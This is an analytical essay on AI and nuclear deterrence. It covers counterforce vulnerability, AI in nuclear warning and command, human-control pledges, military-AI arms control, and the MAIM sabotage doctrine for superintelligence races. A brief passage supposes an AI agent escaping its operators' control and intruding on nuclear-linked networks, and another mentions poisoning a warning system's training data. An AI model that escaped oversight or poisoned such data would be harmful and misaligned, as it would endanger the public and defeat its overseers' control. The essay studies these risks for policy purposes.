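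China looked even more vulnerable. Its 18 intercontinental missiles were all in fixed positions and unfuelled, with their warheads in storage. Lieber and Press doubted that, within ten years, China would have a force able to survive an attack. They were probably right about China's weakness in 2006, but the large build-up that began around 2020 has since reduced it.

Their later article, *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argued more generally that technology was undermining every country's ability to protect its weapons. The evidence on silos is strong. According to their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today.

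An attacker can also now aim several warheads at one silo. This used to be risky because the explosion of a warhead that missed could destroy or deflect the next one (Ludvik 2017, *Article Review 88*). Lieber and Press argue that modern warheads may fail but will almost never miss. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its silo and failures are independent, two warheads per silo would leave about two of 200 silos intact on average, and would destroy all 200 only 13% of the time. Three per silo would destroy them all 82% of the time, provided the defender did not launch first.

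The evidence on hidden forces is weaker. Lieber and Press point out that American-led forces struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, and that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. They also calculated how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could watch. But as Ludvik notes, they concede in a footnote that the result does not apply directly to countries as large as Russia or China. Because current data on submarines are secret, their evidence there comes from the Cold War, when the US Navy tracked noisy Soviet boats.

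In the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines vulnerable. As Cote (2019) argues, whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. An American submarine can disappear into the open Atlantic or Pacific, but a Chinese one generally has to pass between islands to reach deep ocean.

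Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its nuclear arsenal. They had conceded a year earlier that many countries could make their forces much safer "given enough time and motivation" (Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*). The advantage they describe may therefore last only until the weaker side responds, as China eventually did.

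### Why deterrence may hold

AI was a small part of this argument until 2018, when Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND warned that it could undermine mutual vulnerability by 2040. They thought better sensors might expose submarines and mobile missiles (RAND, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, 2018). A state might want this ability only for bargaining, but its rival could not be sure the state would never attack. Geist and Lohn also saw possible benefits, since better analysis could help a government avoid misreading its rival's actions.

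Geist has since argued that AI may help the side that is hiding, because it could design better decoys and deceptions. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports the phrase "fog of war machine" for AI used in this way.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, likewise expect nuclear deterrence to survive. They give their reasons in *Foreign Affairs* (2025) and in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). An attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers and destroy them along with the silos within minutes or hours. It could never rehearse this against the real targets, so a president would have to risk the country on a system that nobody had fully tested.

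Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI for detecting submarines, and found that only the use of AI to analyse passive sonar offered a real but gradual improvement. Software can pick a faint sound out of the noise, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached the microphone. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that the sensors and drones used to search for missile submarines can also protect them by detecting the vessels that hunt them. This should particularly help Russia and China, whose submarines usually stay closer to home.

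Mobile launchers are probably easier to find, because they move over a much smaller area and satellites can see the ground. But following them continuously might take 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, while many countermeasures are cheap. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, or move its launchers more when satellites are out of view. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that earlier studies greatly underestimated the difficulty because they assumed crews would operate their launchers badly.

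Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less reassuring about how governments would respond. A state worried about its deterrent would build more warheads and decoys, and might let lower-ranking officers order a launch. It might also drive its launchers faster, which makes accidents more likely. Each precaution would give the rival a reason to improve its own forces, so the state might keep its second-strike capability but set off an arms race.

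Not everyone thinks a first strike has to be perfect to be worthwhile. The usual academic view is that a strike that left Russia or China with 10% of its weapons would be pointless, because those weapons could still devastate the United States. American officials have long placed more value on limiting damage, and see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. That difference would matter most to a president who thought war was coming anyway, so the need for near-perfect success protects countries least in a severe crisis.

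### The danger of a large AI lead

The strongest recent case that AI could endanger deterrence relies more on cheaper manufacturing than on better detection. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but much too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI might cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A country with a large lead in AI could then build radar satellites, underwater drones and missile defences faster than its rival could build countermeasures.

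In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most practical form of counterforce strike. Most launchers would be in garrison and most submarines in port, as in Lieber and Press's model, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines. Missile defences would intercept any missiles launched by the surviving forces. Pimpale estimates that the leading country could prepare all this within two to five years of gaining a sufficient lead.

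The claim about cost is hard to reconcile fully with the figures offered for it. Pimpale cites two American rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and 21–22% on administration and sales. The remaining 31–51% goes on making and delivering their products, and would still have to be spent if AI did all the research and administration for free. To cut total costs to a tenth, AI would also have to reduce these remaining costs by about 70–80%.

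That is conceivable, because components also take a great deal of engineering work. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost a few thousand. But someone still has to make, test and launch the hardware, and Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit the pace.

Pimpale's plan for missile defence includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At the $22 million each that the Congressional Budget Office assumed for Golden Dome, they would cost $2.2 trillion, not counting replacements. The tenfold reduction would bring this down to $220 billion, which a superpower could afford.

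Pimpale's proposed ways of finding submarines look more doubtful. They include radar to detect wakes and satellite lasers that might find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. But the lasers need clear weather, and a submarine can make its wake fainter by moving slowly or going deeper. Sanchez found no meaningful near-term threat from space-based sensors. Lower prices would let a country buy many more sensors, but would not help much where the signal was too weak to detect.

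Pimpale also hopes that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make it easier for leaders to consider an attack. Such warheads might work against silos, but low yields make moving launchers harder to destroy. The distance at which a blast destroys a target grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. Replacing a 100-kiloton warhead with one of 0.3 kilotons, about the smallest American yield according to Lieber and Press, would therefore reduce the area each warhead covers by a factor of about 48. An attack on a launcher last seen ten minutes earlier would need more than 500 warheads instead of 11.

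The main difficulty for the argument is probably the defender's response. A government that saw tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit could send more submarines to sea and move its launchers out of garrison well before the system was complete. Pimpale replies that the leading country would design answers to countermeasures faster than its rival could invent new ones. This may be true of decoys that software can learn to recognise, but it is less convincing for simple responses that require no invention, such as keeping two more submarines on patrol.

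Some of Pimpale's assumptions about AI may be too cautious. The longer essay forecasts that AI systems will complete software tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 they were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Faster software could help most with analysing images and recordings a state has already collected. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals might not notice such an improvement, but would see new satellites or sensors spread across the ocean. A hidden advance in analysis could therefore expose mobile launchers for a time without giving the defender any reason to respond.

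An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, takes a position between these two. In its view, even a country with a large technological lead probably could not be certain enough to attack nuclear forces on its own initiative. The essay argues that deterrence mainly gains time, which China could use to improve its own AI and protect its weapons. Russia, which has almost no AI industry, might fall further behind until its forces became vulnerable or its economy collapsed. The distinction between the two countries seems useful, though Russia could probably get some help from China and could still use simple countermeasures.

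Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are also unsure whether very capable AI would defeat deterrence. They point out that nuclear weapons can work with technology from the 1950s and that an attacker cannot directly hack weapons that are not connected to a network. But if governments came to believe, even wrongly, that their arsenals were in danger, they might adopt risky protections, such as systems that retaliate automatically.

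### Submarine sanctuaries and limits on trailing

During the Cold War, Soviet officials and some Western arms-control writers proposed limits on hunting missile submarines. One idea was a sanctuary, an area of sea where a country's missile submarines could patrol and the other side's anti-submarine forces would not go. In 1982 Brezhnev suggested that both superpowers withdraw their missile submarines from wide patrol areas and keep them within agreed limits.

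Washington had little to gain from this because its own submarines already hid well in the open ocean, while Soviet ones were easier to find. The US Navy also wanted to be able to sink Soviet submarines, and in 1986 it openly described a strategy of attacking those that carried missiles during a conventional war. The pursuit of advantage explains the American position better than any technical objection does.

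There were also serious technical objections. A sanctuary shows a rival where to look, so a state that relied on one could be worse off if the other side cheated. The state would also struggle to check compliance, because the attack submarines it wanted to exclude are hard to find. If it did detect one, it would face the transparency–security trade-off, because complaining would reveal something about how good its sensors were.

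Another possible limit was a ban on following missile submarines with active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and detects the echoes. A submarine's crew can hear the pulses, so each side could have checked compliance for itself. But the ban would still have allowed crews to follow submarines silently, as American crews usually did.

A modern sanctuary would face many of the same problems. China would probably want one in the South China Sea, where the United States and its allies insist on their right to sail and several countries dispute China's claims. If the US Navy stayed out, it would appear to concede those claims, and it would get little in return because its own submarines do not need a protected area.

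### Counting satellites and inspecting software

Satellites are easier to count than submarines because other countries can see them in orbit. Governments could in principle agree to limit the number of radar satellites, or how often they pass over the same place. One pass a day is enough to count silos, but following a truck that carries missiles requires a new picture every few minutes.

Frequent radar satellite pictures are difficult to limit because many other users want them too. The satellites monitor floods, sea ice and shipping, let armies track tanks, and help governments check that rivals are complying with arms agreements. Many belong to private companies, some in allied countries, so a government whose own satellites were limited could still buy pictures elsewhere.

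In their summary for the Belfer Center, Lieber and Press go further, arguing that American restraint would give up useful options for little benefit. They expect the United States to keep improving surveillance, precision weapons and anti-submarine forces for conventional war, whether or not it wants to threaten nuclear arsenals, so rivals would build up anyway. They are right that a rival could not safely ignore these forces, but governments could still limit activities that are less useful in conventional war, such as continuously following missile submarines in peacetime.

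Software would be harder to limit than satellites. In the earlier calculation, cutting the delay from 30 minutes to 10 reduced the number of warheads needed to a ninth. Faster analysis of the same pictures could provide some of that cut in delay, and nobody outside the organisation running the software would see the change. The program that finds missile launchers might be nearly identical to one that finds tanks or lorries.

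Inspectors could examine the software and its training data, but this would reveal which clues the software relied on. If a rival learned that it recognised launchers by their length or wheel tracks, the rival could disguise those features. The inspected state would then lose its ability to find launchers, even if it had only promised not to improve that ability.

Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but doubts that the leading country would accept one, because only its rival would benefit. This is probably too simple, because Pimpale also expects a threatened rival to enlarge its arsenal, prepare to launch on warning, and perhaps sabotage the leader's AI systems. The leader might give up some of its advantage to avoid those dangers, but only if it believed that its lead was making it less safe. Nixon and Kissinger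 did not believe this about MIRVs in 1970.

### Whether any state has held back

No government is known to have given up a sensor because it might expose a rival's retaliatory forces. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) found that the United States, China and Russia were all using the search for mobile missiles as a model for combining AI, cyber operations and data analysis in their armed forces. The United States has funded research on underwater drones and plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. Lieber and Press wrote in 2016 that Washington was deliberately seeking the ability to defeat enemy nuclear forces, partly through anti-submarine warfare and surveillance.

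Governments have more often refrained from attacking than from acquiring the means to attack. Ludvik observes that in several crises strong powers have considered disarming small nuclear states but have never done so, partly because they feared a conventional war. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. A weaker state can take some comfort from this record, but it cannot count on future leaders to make the same choice.

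The essay *AI and ISR* calls for limits on surveillance that could support a disarming strike and finds none in place. Governments may have adopted such limits in secret, for example by ordering a navy not to follow certain submarines. Secret limits would do little to reassure a rival, which would still have to plan for the sensors it could see and any software hidden from it.

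## AI in nuclear decisions and the pledges of human control, 2018–2026

Governments have been more willing to make promises about AI in their own nuclear command and control, the network that warns leaders of an attack, helps them decide how to respond and carries their orders. Most nuclear powers have said that people will stay in charge. AI could help interpret warnings, advise leaders and commanders, or launch weapons by itself. Each use could make nuclear war more likely in a different way, but each has defenders who think it could make a crisis safer.

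### Warning and assessment

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with far more missiles and partly because he did not trust the new system. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

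Better software might have recognised the reflection. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, cites research suggesting that advanced AI could avoid repeating some past failures by detecting threats more reliably. But AI has few examples to learn from, because nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore, points out that a system might do well in simulations and still fail in use. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the system ignored a particular threat.

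Even a very good system would usually be wrong when it raised an alarm, because attacks are so rare. Suppose that it detects 99% of real attacks. The table shows the chance that an alarm is real:

| Chance of an attack that day | One false alarm in 1,000 days | One false alarm in 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99% |

On an ordinary day, an alarm from the better system is still false about ten times out of eleven. But it gives a false alarm only about once every 270 years, so its operators would probably never have seen one and might trust the system far too much.

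The figures in the first column are a matter of judgement. Leaders have to use intelligence to estimate the chance of an attack, and AI may do more and more of that work. If it wrongly led them to raise that estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand, they would be 99% sure that an alarm was real when they should be only 9% sure.

Governments can reduce the danger of responding to a false alarm by waiting until both satellites and ground radars indicate an attack. If each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. Using one AI program to interpret both would weaken this protection, because a single mistake could affect both readings.

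### Advice to commanders

AI could also summarise intelligence, predict a rival's response and suggest options. A president might have ten minutes of a missile's half-hour flight to decide. If AI cut the analysis by six minutes, the president could use them to think, or the armed forces could come to expect an answer six minutes sooner. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's military wants AI so that it can act faster than its adversaries, which suggests it would not use the saved time to think. "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.

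Liao also worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. RSIS notes that these can look more objective than a colleague's opinion. An officer who rejects one and turns out to be wrong will also have to justify that decision.

Zatsepina is more concerned about systems that work as designed but misclassify a rival's actions. In her account, Russian thinking about deterrence relies more than Western thinking does on coercive signals, ambiguity and early escalation. If Russia moved some nuclear weapons as a warning, software built on American assumptions might classify the move as preparation for an attack. Russian software might then classify the American response as the start of an attack.

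AI advice could also help leaders explore more scenarios, understand a rival's motives better and practise making decisions in a crisis. Zatsepina argues that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, shared protocols and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. This seems too pessimistic about some of the benefits, since a government can train its own leaders without trusting its rivals. The evidence on both sides is thin. Zatsepina describes her argument as conceptual, and Liao says that researchers still lack concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war.

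### Automated launch

The simplest fear is that a machine could launch nuclear weapons without human approval. The Soviet Union came fairly close to this in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, leaders could switch it on in a crisis, and if it then detected signs of nuclear explosions and lost contact with Moscow, it could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker.

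Supporters of automated nuclear retaliation argue that it protects a state's ability to strike back. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if the capital is destroyed has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. In 2019 two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an automated system, arguing that faster missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system, although this may mean a standing order to officers rather than a machine.

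The argument against full automation is that nobody could stop a mistaken launch. If a system had one chance in 1,000 of launching in error each year, the chance of at least one such launch in 50 years would be about 5%. If two rivals ran similar systems, it would be almost 10%. Petrov could doubt a satellite report because Soviet procedures gave him time to do so.

### Promises of human control

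The US Defense Department has defined a person as "in the loop" if that person must select and authorise each of a weapon's targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve what it does.

In early 2021 a commission advising the American government recommended that nuclear powers declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Britain promised in June 2022 to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI. That August it joined the United States and France in promising human control of, and involvement in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited China and Russia to make the same commitment, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*.

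China partly committed to human control on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the American one. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) called this a first for the two countries, which had made little progress on either nuclear arms or AI, but said it was unclear whether anything would follow.

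The statements cover different things, as Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* makes clear:

| State | Recent statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | Informing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, and carrying them out |
| Britain and France | August 2022 | All actions "critical" to informing and carrying out such decisions |
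| China | November 2024, November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; more generally, all relevant weapons systems |
| Russia | 2026 | People play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Decisions on nuclear use (supports the principle and urges others to endorse it) |

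The Western wording goes further than the Lima statement because it covers the information that leaders receive. But it does not specify which actions are critical or how much a person has to do, so an officer who glances at a screen and presses "confirm" might satisfy it. Russia has objected to phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The objection serves Russia's interests, but it is accurate. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

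### The nuclear powers vote against a resolution

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025, called for human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, including any AI in it. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on this and, as far as security allowed, to tell other governments how they were carrying them out. The non-binding resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

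France, Britain and the United States repeated their promise of human control in a joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), and said the General Assembly text gave too little weight to the potential benefits of AI. According to RSIS, Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan wanted the text to cover more than command systems.

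The American vote was part of a wider policy. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to five, according to the United Nations. In its *Explanation of vote* on that resolution, the American delegation said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that Britain and France co-sponsored the broader resolution, so they cannot have shared this objection. They were willing to let the United Nations discuss military AI but opposed its demands about nuclear command. This fits RSIS's suggestion that nuclear powers did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about how they run their forces.

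The broader resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting on military AI in general (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times (*U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control*, 2026).

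### Washington and Beijing in 2026

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China meanwhile announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). Neither government promised any limits, and President Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

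A channel could still be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped its operators' control and broke into a computer network connected to China's nuclear forces. Chinese officers might mistake this for the start of an American attack, and a quick American explanation might persuade them otherwise. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, said in the same article that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree which ones to pass on. The governments would also have to believe each other, since one that had launched a deliberate attack could use the channel to call it an accident.

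Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The peace declaration the leaders issued in Shenzhen did not mention it either.

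The reported agreement is broader than the Lima statement because it applies to all major military operations, but it is a weaker commitment. Both governments included much the same idea in their own summaries in 2024, whereas the only account of an agreement in 2026 came from an American official in a television interview. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how it would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide which operations count as major.

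### Why the promise came easily

Leaders gave up very little by promising to keep the launch decision for themselves, because few would want to hand it to a machine. Senior officers have been wary too. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and wanted the armed forces to adopt AI widely, said nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate.

The promises are weak evidence of restraint because, like the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, they have so far required states to give up little. They do rule out automated launch, which has had some supporters, as Perimeter and Lowther and McGiffin's proposal show. They might matter more in future if a government came to want automation because it feared a surprise attack on its leaders.

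The promises also apply mainly to the last step, the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could receive a warning that AI had interpreted, read an assessment that AI had written, choose from options that AI had ranked, and give the order two minutes later. A person would have made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but most of the dangers described above would remain. No nuclear power has promised to keep AI out of warning or planning, where the armed forces expect it to be useful.

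A rival could check very little about whether humans control a state's nuclear weapons. Budgets, published doctrine, military exercises and laws offer some clues, more of them in the United States than in China or Russia. An inspector could watch a missile crew turn its keys but could not be sure that no other circuit would fire the missile. Inspecting the warning software would be harder, because engineers could change it as soon as the inspector left. Inspections would also reveal how launch orders travel, which an attacker would need to know to block them. The transparency–security trade-off is probably as severe here as anywhere.

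States can keep a promise without checks if breaking it would gain them little. In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's model, the gain from arming was 6, and a deal needed about a 49% chance of detecting a failed attempt to cheat. If secretly automating a launch system were worth only 0.5, the temptation to cheat would be slightly negative (−0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.005), and the deal would need no detection. Secretly using AI to assess warnings faster might be worth much more, in which case a limit on it would need monitoring that nobody can do.

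### Which limits on military AI might hold

Before most of these promises were made, researchers had considered which kinds of limit were plausible. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, accept that a ban on all military uses of AI would probably fail, because the technology is so widely available and has so many civilian uses, but they see more hope for limits on particular uses.

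*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains the success of arms control by how much states want a limit and how workable it is. States weigh a weapon's military value against its harms, including its effect on stability. Nuclear weapons are more terrible than chemical ones, but governments have found chemical weapons easier to give up because they are less useful in war. A workable limit is one that states can define clearly, comply with and verify, preferably without needing too many countries to agree.

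By these tests, a rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch does fairly well. Automating that order has little military value to most governments, only nine states have to comply, and the rule is easy to state, although nobody can verify compliance. A limit on AI in warning systems does badly on nearly every test. This matches what governments have and have not promised, but it supports the theory only modestly, because Britain, France and the United States were already making their promises in 2022.

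Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, argues from the history of nuclear weapons that norms can slow the spread of a technology once institutions support them, and that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. The second claim resembles Emanuel Adler's explanation of the Soviet change of mind on missile defence and is open to the same doubts.

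Maas's third lesson is that assurances of meaningful human control are largely inadequate. He expects many military uses of AI to be prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are almost inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. In such systems, small faults combine in ways that operators cannot follow in time. Petrov's case is some evidence against Maas's view, because a person at the end of the chain did catch the error. But Petrov had a fairly simple report from a system he distrusted. An officer reading a confident assessment from software that had never been wrong would find an error much harder to catch.

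In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether. Michaela Dodge also co-wrote the National Institute for Public Policy's study of the action–reaction theory, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that traditional arms control counts weapons and caps them, whereas AI is a general capability. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, with nothing for an inspector to see. They also expect that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts and companies would ensure US compliance. They would instead deny China advanced chips, chip-making tools and expertise, although they concede that some restricted technology gets past current controls. For example, Chinese organisations have sought access to restricted chips through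 cloud services, and prosecutors in Singapore have charged three men over servers that may have contained such chips.

Their technical argument is strong against attempts to cap the capabilities of a rival's AI, but it does not settle whether states can limit particular uses, because arms control has never consisted only of counting weapons. The American pledge on anti-satellite weapons restricts one kind of test, and the ABM Treaty banned certain tests as well as capping interceptors. Bruun and colleagues report that many governments, in submissions to the UN secretary-general, asked for rules on how armed forces use AI instead of rules on the technology.

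The argument about cheating is also much weaker here. If China secretly automated its nuclear launches, the United States would be in more danger, but automating its own launches would not make it safer, so it could keep its promise whatever China did. The argument is more persuasive for AI used in warning and advice, where a state that held back might be slower than a rival that did not.

Export controls, Dodge and Hochberg's preferred remedy, might slow Chinese AI but would give the United States no say in how China used it. They could even do harm in nuclear warning, where each side has an interest in the other's system working well. A Chinese officer with poor software is more likely to mistake sunlight on a cloud for an American missile.

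## Restraint in the race for the most powerful AI, 2025–2026

A rule about who may order a nuclear launch does not slow the development of AI. Several American companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Most writers call a system that roughly matches people artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one that far exceeds them superintelligence. Some fear that the first state to control such a system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all its rivals and keep doing so.

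### How AI might give one state a decisive lead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the most widely discussed version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They worry most about AI that carries out AI research. Once it needs no human help, each generation of systems could quickly design a better one, and a lead of a few months might become enormous. The leading state could then use its systems to design weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the paper, that the speed of invention would matter more than any particular weapon, because rivals could never catch up.

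In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would help a state much against a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A superpower with AGI would face the same problem. Even a perfect missile defence might not solve it, because a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear weapons into a rival's cities, just as traffickers smuggle huge quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries.

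The lead might not last either. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, points out that weapons invented in one country have usually spread quickly to others able to build them. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could probably steal an American model.

These are good reasons to think a decisive advantage unlikely, but they may not prevent a war. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst writing in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units if it is overpowered and 30 if it attacks its rival's AI projects. If the attack were certain to work, the government would do better to attack once it believed the chance of being overpowered was above 30%, whatever the real chance. If the attack had only a 50% chance of working, the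 threshold would be 60%.

Such an attack would be a preventive war, or a smaller preventive act, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It could involve missiles, computer attacks, sabotage or the assassination of researchers. Mueller notes that China might have no interest in attacking, because its leaders may be content to let the Americans develop AGI first and then copy it. In that case, wrecking American laboratories would be counterproductive.

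### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects anyway, and want to turn those threats into a stable system, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would make clear that it will disable any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, starting with covert interference in model training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. States would mainly try to deter fully automated AI research.

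Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because the most advanced AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Many laboratories also have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. They want governments to agree on a series of increasingly severe responses, talk about where the limits lie, and eventually inspect each other's data centres. They also want governments to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation.

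That last proposal closely resembles the ABM Treaty, which left the superpowers' cities largely undefended against missiles. Under MAIM, the great powers would leave their data centres exposed to attack, so that none would fear that another was secretly racing to build superintelligence.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the timing differs. A government with a second-strike capability can wait, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds, based on a guess about how close the rival is. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts Cold War logic, in which peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike.

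Mazarr was also one of three RAND analysts who replied to the proposal within days. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, made several objections:

- Neither country could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
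- A state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on.
- Each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could easily lead to an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence, and that governments would face them even without MAIM. They are partly right, since fear of a rival's AI does not depend on any doctrine. But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage a dangerous project will find it harder to do nothing when the evidence is unclear.

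Their answer about what a state would lose by halting is better. If the threat applies only to automated research, a state that avoids such research can keep its data centres and develop AI in other ways, so it would have something to lose by going further.

Deterrence depends on knowing what a rival is doing inside its laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the deterrence proposal understates how hard this is. If AI takes over a company's research task by task, there may also be no particular week in which that research becomes automated. One critic fears that the final stage could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond, though Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years.

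Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. This is a weak precedent for the United States and China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with if attacked.

### Protecting AI projects, or not building superintelligence

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would show by its conduct that it does not mean to subjugate anyone. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. It would make its society better able to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents, partly by hiding, dispersing and duplicating data centres to protect them.

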